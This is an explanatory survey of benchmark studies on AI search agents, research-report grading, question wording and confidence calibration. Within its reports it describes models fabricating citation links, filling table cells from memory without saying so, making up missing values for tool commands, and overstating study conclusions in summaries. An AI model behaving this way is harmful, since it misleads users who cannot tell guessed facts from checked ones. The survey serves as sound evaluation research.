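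The grading software gives zero to any reply without a readable table that has the right columns. Otherwise it matches rows by a key column, such as the concert date, and compares the cells in each matched row. Some columns require an exact match, while others allow small numerical differences or let a language model judge whether two names mean the same venue. The score for cells, called F1, combines claim accuracy and coverage:

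$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct cells}}{\text{cells in the answer} + \text{cells in the reference}}$$

The row score works the same way, but a row counts as correct only if every cell in it is correct. The strictest score is the share of questions for which the table has no missing rows, extra rows or wrong cells.

OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, describes a small example on its *WideSearch* results page. A model had to list the abortion clinics operating in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, with each clinic's county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. It listed three of the six clinics in the reference table and gave Saturday hours for one that was closed on Saturdays.

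| | Correct | In the answer | In the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 14 | 15 | 30 | 62% |
| Rows | 2 | 3 | 6 | 44% |
| Whole table | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Claim accuracy was 93%, so someone checking the answer line by line would find only one mistake. The missing clinics lowered the score far more, and a reader could not tell from the answer that any were missing.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

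At launch, the best system on *WideSearch* was a team of agents running OpenAI's o3. It completed 5.1% of the tables, with a row score of 38% and a cell score of 57%. People working alone, with any tools they liked, completed 20%, but that is only four tables, because ten people answered two questions each.

OpenRouter tested newer models in August 2026. These are their results with the search engine Perplexity and up to 25 rounds of searching:

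| Model | Cell score | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 20.2% |

Both scores are much higher than at launch, and similar to those of people working alone. The comparison is rough because OpenRouter's models could read only excerpts from search results, not full pages, which probably lowered their scores. But the questions had also been public for a year, so some answers may have entered the training data. GPT-5.6 Sol's 21% comes from 100 questions and has a margin of error of about eight points. OpenRouter did not test GPT-6 Astra.

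Claude Opus 5 completed about as many tables as GPT-5.6 Sol, although its cell score was 16 points lower, so it must have done much worse on the tables it failed to complete. Whole-table success doesn't measure this difference, because a table with one wrong cell scores the same as an empty one.

*WideSearch* also gave a model called Kimi K2 up to 128 attempts at each question. With 128 attempts, the best attempt's cell score averaged close to 80%, but the model produced a complete table for fewer than 20% of the questions. *WideSearch* identified the best attempt by comparing each one with the reference table, which a user wouldn't have. So the experiment suggests that the model could find most of the facts individually, but it doesn't offer users a way to get a better table.

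Grading errors may make whole-table success look lower than it is. The grading software agreed with human experts on about 98% of cells. At that rate, a table of 1,000 cells would have about 20 disagreements, and a perfect table fails if the software wrongly rejects even one cell. Some tables passed, so the disagreements must be unevenly spread across tables.

### Complete lists with incomplete rows

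*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) used 228 smaller tables on Korean subjects to separate finding the members of a set from filling in facts about them. One question asks for every low-cost airline operating in Korea in June 2026, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and fleet size. An agent that misses Aero K, one of the nine airlines, has an incomplete list. Even after naming all nine, an agent has to look up each airline's fleet size, which may be on a different page from the list of names.

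Jeong tested 20 agents and scored each stage separately. (Jeong's "item" score refers to members of the set, whereas the same term in *WideSearch* refers to cells.)

| Agent | Members | Cells in matched rows | Complete rows | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 74.3% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.6% | 75.6% | 51.6% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.4% | 63.9% | 45.0% | 12.3% |
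| GPT-5.4-mini | 82.3% | 55.9% | 33.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.4% | 22.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 got the membership substantially right on 82% of the tables. On 66% of all tables, it had the right members but at least one wrong cell. Weaker agents failed at an earlier stage. For instance, Qwen3.6-35B often returned no readable table.

Leaving members out was a bigger problem in *WideSearch*, where coverage was well below claim accuracy. For the three agents that Jeong examined closely, coverage and accuracy were about equal for membership. These newer agents may be better at finding complete sets, but Jeong's tables are also much smaller, averaging 64 cells to fill in.

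#### Wider tables and grids

Jeong controlled difficulty through the number of columns and whether the rows form a simple list or a grid that combines two sets. One grid question covers Korea's 17 provinces and major cities in the 2018 and 2022 local elections, which makes 34 rows, and asks for each winner's name, party, age and vote share, along with the turnout. The results pages give the winners and parties, but the agent has to find each winner's age in a separate biography.

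Easy tables are narrow lists, medium tables are either wide or a grid, and hard tables are both. These are the average scores across all 20 agents:

| | Median columns | Members | Complete rows | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (116 tables) | 3 | 79.3% | 43.5% | 11.3% |
| Medium (67 tables) | 5 | 72.2% | 30.2% | 9.1% |
| Hard (45 tables) | 7 | 73.1% | 23.4% | 6.4% |

Stronger agents' scores fell less as difficulty increased. GPT-5.5's row score fell from 58.9% on easy tasks to 48.1% on hard ones, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 42.6% to 18.8%.

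The averages don't show how much of the fall came from the extra columns and how much from the grid, because hard tables have both. The tables also differ in other ways. All the medium and hard tables require information from more than one page, while some easy ones need only one, and two-thirds of the hard tables are about sports seasons.

Longer lists did not have lower row scores, which averaged 35% for tables of 8 to 15 rows, 31% for 16 to 30, and 35% for longer ones. Jeong points out that many of the longest lists are sports seasons, which are easy to work through systematically. A longer list still has more rows that could contain an error, so this result doesn't mean that a complete table is equally likely at any length.

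Errors also cluster, which makes perfect tables more common than the simple compounding formula predicts. A typical easy table has 14 rows. If each row independently had a 54% chance of being right, fewer than one such table in 5,000 would be perfect. GPT-5.5 got 19% of all the tables completely right, so some must be much easier than others.

#### Which cells are wrong

Jeong compared accuracy by cell type for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini combined. Accuracy was 58% for dates, 56% for names, 55% for numbers, 51% for choices from a fixed set and 49% for free text, so exact answers were slightly more reliable than open-ended ones. Models have been found to recall exact dates poorly, but in this test the agent could copy a date from a page. The grading also accepted a date that matched the reference only to the year.

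Some free-text answers marked wrong were acceptable. GPT-5.5 named all 12 cast members in one season of a dating show, but seven rows failed, largely because of wording. For example, it gave a number of children where the reference answer was "yes", and wrote "Seoul" instead of "Seoul, Korea". When Jeong had a language model reconsider rejected names, places and free text, it accepted 35% of GPT-5.5's rejected answers and 9% of those from the weaker K-EXAONE. Re-scoring nine of the agents this way raised their row scores by only 0.8 to 4.9 points, so most of the failed rows contained real disagreements with the reference.

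The reference tables may also be wrong. AI models built them, and Jeong's software kept a column if a second search agreed with at least 60% of its values. A native speaker reviewed only a sample of the tables. If a reference gives an airline's old fleet size, an agent that finds the current one has that cell marked wrong, along with the row and the table. Jeong doesn't estimate how often this happens, so the gap between 92.8% of members and 53.7% of rows is probably real but may be smaller than it looks.

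### More searches and more agents

Agents that search more do not necessarily score higher. Qwen3.6-35B averaged 66 tool calls per table on Ko-WideSearch and had one of the lowest row scores, while GPT-5.5 averaged 33. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the most accurate agent made a median of 14 searches and the least accurate made 33. Jeong concludes that neither more searching nor more spending closes the gap.

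But these comparisons involve different models, and a weak model may search more because it keeps failing. OpenRouter ran a better test, keeping the model the same and changing the search limit. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's limit from 1 round to 25 increased the cell score by 3 to 9 points and the share of complete tables by 3 to 8 points, depending on the search engine. With Perplexity, complete tables rose from 13% to 21%, while the cost per question rose from 26 to 83 cents. More searching therefore helped the model somewhat, but about four in five tables still had an error.

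Dividing the work among several agents can help too. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDESEEK-R1*, trained a small model to split a question into parts and give them to copies of itself that work in parallel. Each copy receives only its own part, so text about one company doesn't interfere with research on another. The system had a cell score of 40.0% on WideSearch, compared with 28.1% for a single-agent version of the same size. Adding parallel agents kept raising the score, whereas letting one agent work for longer soon stopped helping. But only 0.4% of the system's tables were complete, compared with 0.3% for the single agent, so most of the improvement was in tables that still had errors.

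### Questions with one hidden fact

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests the opposite kind of question. Each of its 1,266 questions has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. One question in a similar Chinese test describes an athlete who won several world titles, was the first in his sport to defend a certain major title, and became the first men's singles Olympic champion after a rule change. The answer is the badminton player Lin Dan.

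Agents now answer most BrowseComp questions correctly. The top score on the website LLM Reference is 92.1%, which the developer Moonshot reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. In June, R&D World (2026) listed developer-reported scores of 88.0% for a single agent running Claude Mythos 5 and 93.3% for several agents.

Two models have scores on both kinds of test:

| Model | BrowseComp | Complete tables on Ko-WideSearch |
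|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (single agent) | 84.3% | 16.2% |

A model with search can be much more reliable on a narrow question about an obscure fact than on a request for a complete table of public information. The size of the gap is uncertain because the developers ran BrowseComp with their own tools, while Jeong used one setup for every model and asked questions in Korean.

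The gap also depends on whether success is measured per fact or per whole answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's cell score on WideSearch was 84.0%, about the same as GPT-5.5's score on BrowseComp. A BrowseComp answer is a single fact, while a WideSearch table may require a thousand, so similar accuracy per fact leads to very different rates of fully correct answers.

Agents also fail differently on lists than on questions with a single answer. In *Explore Before Committing* (2026), about 78% of failed attempts on BrowseComp went wrong before the agent had found a reliable direction for its search. Once an agent has a plausible name, it can check it against each clue in the question. A request for a list rarely provides a similar way to check that the list is complete, so an agent that has found eight airlines may have no evidence that there is a ninth.

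*DeepWideSearch*, from October 2025, combines the two tasks. One question requires an agent to identify Lin Dan from clues and then list his competition results from 2010 to 2020 in a table. The best system completed 2.39% of the tables. Identifying the subject was far from enough to complete a table. With a search agent, GPT-5 identified the subject 74% of the time, compared with 58% without search, but its row score rose only from 9.6% to 11.0%. On a group of questions with easier clues, systems identified the subject 89% of the time but had an average row score of 16%. These models are now more than a year old.

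Some agents identified the right subject but filled in the table from memory instead of looking up the facts. Others opened too few pages or gave up after a failed search and returned an empty table. In about a quarter of cases, the agent collected more text than the model could process at once. A user who sees only the finished table may not be able to tell which cells the agent looked up and which it remembered or guessed.

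### Checking a research report

People often want an explanation instead of a table, and developers offer "deep research" tools that search for several minutes and write a long report with citations. *WideSearch* tried to include such tools but found that they often wrote a report containing several tables instead of the single table requested.

Tests of written answers also show that an answer can be mostly right but incomplete. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Fable 5 averaged 88.0% on 615 business questions under standard scoring but 50.9% under "Complete Answer" scoring, which presumably requires every part of an answer to be right. Differences between models were also larger under the stricter scoring. GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3 Flash Preview by 6 points under standard scoring and by 16 under "Complete Answer" scoring.

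For a report with citations, a grader can check three things about each claim:

1. Does the link lead to a real page?
2. Does the page support the claim?
3. Is the claim true?

A claim can pass one check and fail another. An outdated price that is copied correctly passes the first two checks and fails the third. A report may also state a true fact and cite a page that doesn't mention it.

An April 2026 study found that 3 to 13% of the links that AI systems cited were fabricated. At those rates, a report with 40 links would contain about one to five fabricated ones. Search should make this error avoidable, because software can copy the address of every page it opens instead of relying on the model's memory. Readers can fairly easily detect a fabricated link by clicking on it, though a dead link may also point to a page that has been removed. Finding real pages that don't support the claims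 they are cited for takes longer, and the 3 to 13% does not include them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes DRACO, a test from the search company Perplexity. The test has 100 tasks based on real users' questions. For each task, experts wrote criteria for factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citation quality. A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks into a score.

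When Perplexity published DRACO, the best system scored 68% on factual accuracy and 65% on citation quality. The factual accuracy score combines the accuracy of a report's claims with its coverage. For example, if the criteria for a report on treating depression include a particular side effect, a report that omits it can lose marks even if every sentence is true. The 68% therefore doesn't mean that 32% of the system's claims were false, and we can't compare it directly with OpenAI's error rates per claim.

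### Errors that appear when a model combines sources

Checking claims one at a time misses some of the most important errors in a report, the clearest being omissions. A report on a drug could describe five successful trials accurately and leave out two that failed. Every claim and citation would pass, but the report would mislead readers about how well the drug works. A grader can detect this only by knowing about the missing trials, so tests such as DRACO need experts to decide in advance what a good report should contain.

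A summary can also state a conclusion more broadly than its source does. Suppose a trial found that an app reduced symptoms of depression in 80 university students over six weeks. The summary "The app reduces symptoms of depression" leaves out who was studied, for how long, and that it was a single trial. Software that looks for a supporting source may still accept the summary, because the trial did find a reduction in symptoms.

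Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured this problem in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for changes such as "the treatment was effective in this study" becoming "the treatment is effective". Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

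Those models were given the source text, so neither obscurity nor a failed search can explain the result. It suggests that a model may copy every number correctly and still misstate what a study found. Newer models in the comparison tended to do worse than older ones, but all the models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current research tools. A broader conclusion can also be true if other studies support it.

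Sources can also contradict each other. Wikidata and Wikipedia, for example, give different founding years for Makran Medical College, and a report could cite either one without mentioning the disagreement. It could even give different years in two sections, and a grader who checked each claim only against its citation would accept both. To catch the error, the grader has to compare claims with one another and judge which source is more reliable.

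### How far graders agree

Automatic graders agree with people less often as answers become more open-ended. Agreement was about 98% for table cells in WideSearch, 89% for statements in biographies with Zhao and colleagues' method, and 75% for claims in everyday ChatGPT responses with OpenAI's grader. The graders and procedures also differ, so the type of answer may not explain the whole drop.

Grading whole reports takes even more judgement, such as deciding whether an analysis is deep enough or a source is good enough. Anthropic notes that, according to the original DRACO paper, changing the grading model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of systems. A system that scores 68% with one grading model might score 50% or 85% with another for the same reports. DRACO is therefore more useful for choosing between two research tools than for estimating how reliable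 either one is.

Anthropic graded each report five times and averaged the scores, which reduces random variation but does not correct for a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Because the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available, Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6 instead. We therefore can't tell how much research tools have improved by comparing Anthropic's scores with the 68% from DRACO's launch. That would require grading the old and new reports with the same judge.

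## Studies of how the wording of a question changes accuracy

Someone interested in Tesla's finances can type "Tell me about Tesla" or ask for a summary of the company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2024. The longer prompt leaves the model less to guess. Adding detail in this way is different from asking about a more obscure topic, which usually lowers accuracy. Some kinds of detail improve answers, but others have no effect or make them worse.

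### A comparison of 370,000 questions

The largest study of wording compares different questions instead of rewriting them. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, took 369,837 questions from 13 research datasets, which include trivia, school science exams and questions about Wikipedia passages. They call these "real-world queries", but people wrote most of them for tests, not to get help from a chatbot. Their procedure used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o:

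1. Reword each question six times without changing its meaning, so that the model can't rely on having memorised the original.
2. Answer all six versions, and score each answer by how well it matches a reference answer.
3. Label the question "safe" if no answer is wrong, "borderline" if one to three are wrong, and "risky" if four or more are wrong.
4. Mark which of 17 features the question has, such as negation or rare words.

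They then estimated how strongly each feature was associated with a worse label, expressed as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 2.38, those odds become about 0.60, a risk of 37%. A ratio of 1 means no association, and one below 1 means a lower risk.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Share of questions with the feature |
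|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 18% |
| Complex clauses | 1.76 | 16% |
| Negation | 1.36 | 4% |
| Excessive details | 1.28 | 2% |
| Rare words | 1.10 | 11% |
| Domain specificity (specialised terms) | 1.00 | 81% |
| Superlatives | 0.90 | 8% |
| Answerability | 0.33 | 93% |

Lack of specificity raised the odds more than any other feature. A question lacked specificity if it omitted a necessary time, place or name, had several plausible readings, or left the task unclear. Some features that confuse human readers barely mattered. Rare words raised the odds by only 10%, and superlatives slightly lowered them. Watson and colleagues put negation in the same group, although it raised the odds by 36%, the third-largest increase in the table. Specialised terms made no difference, but GPT-4o found them in 81% of the questions, so the label may be too broad to separate technical questions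 from ordinary ones.

These are correlations, and the questions also differ in format and dataset, which the ratios in the table don't adjust for. Only 8% of questions were risky when the prompt included a passage to answer from, compared with 23% of multiple-choice questions and 45% of open questions without a passage. A separate calculation compared questions that were alike in format, dataset and other features. Questions that lacked specificity were still 20 to 21 percentage points more likely to be risky. The difference was 8 to 10 points for questions with complex clauses and 1 to 2 points for questions with rare words.

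Even the adjusted figures do not account for unmeasured factors, such as how obscure the subject is. They also count some true answers as errors. For example, if a question asks who won the final and the reference answer is for one tournament, a correct answer for another tournament is marked wrong. Adding the tournament's name to the question would fix that error, but the model may already have been able to name both winners.

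The ratio for answerability is even harder to interpret. GPT-4o marked a question as answerable if the passage or widely known facts were enough to settle it. Because GPT-4o also had to answer the questions, it may simply have marked the ones it could answer. Watson and colleagues give no adjusted figure for this feature, because too few answerable and unanswerable questions were otherwise alike. The result is also of little use to someone writing a prompt, because rewording can't make some questions answerable, such as whether a share price will crash next month.

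Across all the questions, longer prompts had a lower risk, probably because many of the longest ones included a passage with the answer. Among open questions, the risk rose with length, so the overall correlation can mislead.

### Rewriting the same question

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by changing the wording of a fixed set of questions. Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, had GPT-4 write 30 detailed reasoning tasks, six of each of five kinds, and then rewrite each one twice to make it vaguer. The detailed versions averaged 124 tokens and the vaguest averaged 57. With no extra instructions, GPT-4 got 60% of the vaguest versions right and 83% of the detailed ones. For o3-mini, the figures were 34% and 68%. The gain depended heavily on the kind of task:

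| Kind of task | Vaguest version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 45% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 86% |
| Understanding code | 48% | 77% |
| Common sense | 71% | 79% |
| Decisions | 52% | 54% |

Kim told GPT-4 to take out "guidance and constraints", so the rewriting probably removed information as well as changing the wording. In a maths problem, a constraint can be a number that the solution needs. If the detailed version gives a train's speed and the vague one says only that the train is fast, nobody can work out from the vague version when it arrives. The large gain in maths may therefore show little more than that models need those numbers to solve the problems.

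The experiment is also small. With six tasks of each kind, each task is worth 17 points, so the gains for common sense and decisions could easily be due to chance. Nobody checked the tasks by hand, and GPT-3.5 graded the answers. Kim also describes o3-mini as a variant of GPT-3.5 and reports that it scored well below GPT-4, which is surprising for a newer model that OpenAI built for reasoning.

In *Prompt Engineering*, a master's thesis that appeared online in May 2025, Schreiter (2024) tested a subtler change, using software to replace individual words with more general or more specific ones, such as "dog" with "poodle". The questions covered science, medicine, law and school maths. Schreiter changed nouns in 1,731 of them and verbs in 1,298, and tested four models with 3 to 123 billion parameters.

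For each model and dataset, Schreiter compared ten versions of the questions and calculated the correlation between average word specificity and accuracy. Only five of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, and all five were negative. Of the 12 correlations for nouns, one was significant. The clearest pattern was in the maths problems, where three of the four models were less accurate when the verbs were more specific (correlations between −0.78 and −0.89).

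The swaps themselves may have lowered accuracy. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" changes the meaning, and the model that chose the intended sense of each word was right only 79% of the time in a check. The largest drop for nouns came from replacing every eligible noun with a more general one, so accuracy could fall whether words became more general or more specific. In a maths problem, the verb often determines the calculation, as when someone buys apples or gives them away, so a slightly wrong verb could change the answer.

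Schreiter also reports a range of specificity in which models do best, but bases it on the number of correct answers at each level rather than the share, so the range may only show where most of the questions are. The thesis is weak evidence that specific verbs themselves reduce accuracy. But, like the ratio of 1.00 for specialised terms, it suggests that users gain little from replacing ordinary words with technical ones.

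### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

A prompt can make its subject clear without stating everything the answer should contain. Someone who asks a model to plan a seven-day trip to China in July may want reminders about visas and the weather but not mention either. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied 60 such requirements, 20 each for travel advice, explanations of computer code and product descriptions. They measured how often answers from three models met each requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

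Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the success rate by 22.6% on average, but the effect varied widely. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They reached that rate for 71% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but for only 23% of requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as including a weather warning. This measure is closer to coverage than to claim accuracy, because leaving out a visa reminder makes an answer incomplete rather than false.

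Stating every requirement in the prompt is not a complete solution. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them, or about 16 per answer, and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. If GPT-4o's failures were independent, only about 5% of its answers would meet all 19, so errors compound in long lists of instructions as they do in long tables. Some requirements conflicted, such as those about format, but models also met others less often with no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o became 81% less likely to use analogies and examples.

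Yang and colleagues then had software search for the best set of requirements to include in a prompt for Llama. The resulting prompts were 41 to 45% shorter and raised the average success rate by 3.8%, partly by leaving out requirements that the model met anyway. A user without such software has to guess what the model will do by default, and the defaults can change. When developers updated a model, the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

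This evidence is stronger than that from the two smaller experiments because each requirement appeared equally often across the prompts, and the software that checked the answers agreed with people 95.6% of the time. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow long lists of requirements better.

### Details that make answers worse

A question can include irrelevant details, as when someone asks for a definition of mitosis and mentions a notebook from a trip to Italy. Watson and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.28 for excessive details, but only 7,141 questions had them, and too few of the questions without them were similar enough for a fair comparison.

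*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests from the company Giskard, provides better evidence. It tested whether 17 models could turn a request into a correct command for another program, such as a restaurant search. Adding information to the request lowered accuracy. Removing a value that the program needed lowered it more, because the models tended to make up the missing value instead of holding back the command.

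A false detail in a question can also mislead a model. Most assumptions are harmless, though. Of the questions that Watson and colleagues studied, 87% took something for granted, and the odds ratio for those that did was only 1.06. Le Jeune and colleagues tested false assumptions by basing some of their questions on satirical news. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. In their example of a bad answer, a model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders.

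Ten of the 17 models rejected false claims or expressed doubt about them significantly less often, by up to 15%, when the prompt was worded more confidently. The three Claude models showed no significant effect. Each model received about 580 prompts containing pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Some prompts began with wording like "Could it be true that" and others with "I firmly believe that".

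Asking for a short answer can have a similar effect. Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%, and the drop was significant in 11 of the 17 models, probably because explaining why a question is mistaken takes more words. When the premise is sound, brevity may help a little, since GPT-4o's 100-word biographies had higher claim accuracy than its 500-word ones. The risk is mainly in questions that rest on an error, which the person asking usually doesn't know about. All 17 models are now old, and none was a reasoning model.

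Even true details about the person asking can lead a model to leave facts out. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) put four questions about quitting smoking to six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while posing as 12 invented people. For half of the 2,880 responses, the model was also told to give everyone the same core facts. In the other half, five of the six models covered fewer of the seven kinds of facts the study counted when the person claimed expertise than when the person was a novice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, covering an average of 4.2 kinds for novices and 2.7 for people who claimed expertise.

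Some of these omissions could be sensible, since a lung doctor may not need to read about withdrawal symptoms. The invented experts also had different jobs and smoking histories from the novices, and software counted the facts by searching for particular terms. GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22% of its answers to teenagers, compared with 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. But US regulators have not approved those drugs for adolescents, so a complete answer for a teenager may differ from one for an adult.

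### What people leave out

In the studies described so far, researchers supplied the prompts. People with a real problem have to decide what to mention, and they may not know what matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read descriptions of medical problems, chose one of five types of care ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

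| | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The models did far better alone than with users. Participants without a chatbot also did better than chatbot users at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. The models alone were right about the type of care 56.3% of the time, while chatbot users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as participants without a chatbot.

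The table shows two separate losses. One occurred before the model gave advice, because people often didn't tell it enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors learn to interview patients because a patient may not know which symptoms are important.

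Participants also lost accuracy after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were right. Participants named an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, and the share that were right was hardly higher. A fuller first message would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

Extra detail sometimes made the models' answers worse. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, its response focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Similar descriptions also sometimes produced different advice. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended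 lying down in a dark room.

Because the assignment was random, the study is strong evidence that these chatbots didn't help people name the right conditions. It is weaker evidence about why they didn't help. No group received a complete message to send, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 94.9% was due to missing details. Thirty conversations are also a small sample. One correct condition was enough to score, so a model that listed many had an advantage over a person who listed one.

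A second test suggests that information gets lost in conversation. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full description and had it play the patient, with instructions to use plain language and keep its messages fairly short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much less often than the models working directly from the description. The study ran from August to October 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots.

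### Clarifying questions

Chatbots increasingly ask for missing details before they answer. This should help with incomplete requests, but it can also affect how carefully people read the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

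The researchers prepared all the answers in advance. Each participant saw one answer that met every stated requirement and two that each failed to meet one. In one task, for example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. One faulty answer recommended a lock that participants could install themselves, as they preferred, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
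|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they also accepted more faulty answers. They accepted 60% of faulty answers unchanged when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. That part of the answer may have seemed safe because the assistant had followed the preference they had just given.

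Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because answers that followed clarifying questions suited people's preferences better. The experiment doesn't measure whether such questions make a model more accurate. If people accept 39% of faulty answers without clarifying questions and 52% with them, then as a rough estimate, the share of answers that are faulty must fall by at least a quarter before people accept fewer faulty answers overall. A good clarifying question could well reduce errors that much when the original request was very vague, but is less likely to when the request already contained everything the model needed.

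### When adding detail helps

Adding a detail to a question helps most when the model would otherwise have to guess it, such as which Rochester someone means or how fast a train is going. It can't supply a different fact that the model never learned. Saying that Mark Bils is an economist helps the model identify him, but not recall his birthday. With web search, the same detail may help more because it can lead to a better query.

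It makes sense to state unusual requirements for an answer's contents, like a visa reminder, and leave out those that a model meets by default. If users aren't sure of a detail, it is safer to ask about it than to assert it, because confident wording affected many of the models in *Phare*.

Deciding what to include is hardest for people who don't know which details matter, like most of the participants with medical problems. They are probably safer including too much than too little. Bean and colleagues deliberately included irrelevant information about lifestyle and medical history in the descriptions they gave the models, and the models still named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In the restaurant searches and similar tasks, missing information also hurt performance more than extra information did.

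## Measurements of whether models know when they will be wrong

Even a well-worded question can get a wrong answer, and a wrong answer usually reads like a right one. It would help if the model could warn the user, either by giving a confidence score or by declining to answer. But a given score has to correspond to roughly the same accuracy in every subject, and declining helps only if the model does it mainly when it would have been wrong.

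### Confidence in different subjects

Calibration errors can cancel between subjects, just as they can between well-known and obscure topics. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 history answers, of which 95 are right, and to each of 100 maths answers, of which 65 are right. It looks perfectly calibrated overall because 80% of its answers are right, but a student who uses it only for maths will get wrong answers 35% of the time, not the expected 20%.

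*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) describes this problem, using the same two subjects as its example. It proposes a second model that takes a few questions from a subject, without the answers, and predicts how to adjust the first model's confidence in that subject. In the example, it should change a confidence of 80% to 95% for history and to 65% for maths. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the method lowered the calibration error of Google's PaLM 2 Large by 16% compared with temperature scaling, a standard method that makes the same correction for every subject.

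The adjustment can't tell the student which 35 maths answers are wrong, because all 100 move from 80% to 65% together.

More recent models still have very different calibration in different subjects. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, had them solve it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. The problems were 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems, 400 logic puzzles and 201 questions about local news in Marathi, a language of western India. Each cell gives the figure before and after the model answered:

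| | GPT-5.4, calibration error | GPT-5.4, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6, calibration error | Claude Sonnet 4.6, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Maths | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |
| Local facts in Marathi | 0.421 → 0.287 | 0.521 → 0.579 | 0.378 → 0.255 | 0.558 → 0.616 |

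Claude's confidence before answering was off by an average of 7 points on trivia and 34 on logic, so a user can't assume it is equally reliable on both. GPT-5.4's confidence on trivia distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.567), so adjusting it to match the model's average accuracy would still leave most wrong answers hard to tell from right ones.

Answering usually improved the estimates, especially Claude's in maths, but it made Claude's worse on logic puzzles. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty. The maths and logic figures may overstate how badly the models judge themselves, because Kale limited replies to 450 tokens. If the limit cut off a solution before the final answer, a model that had correctly predicted it could solve the problem would look overconfident.

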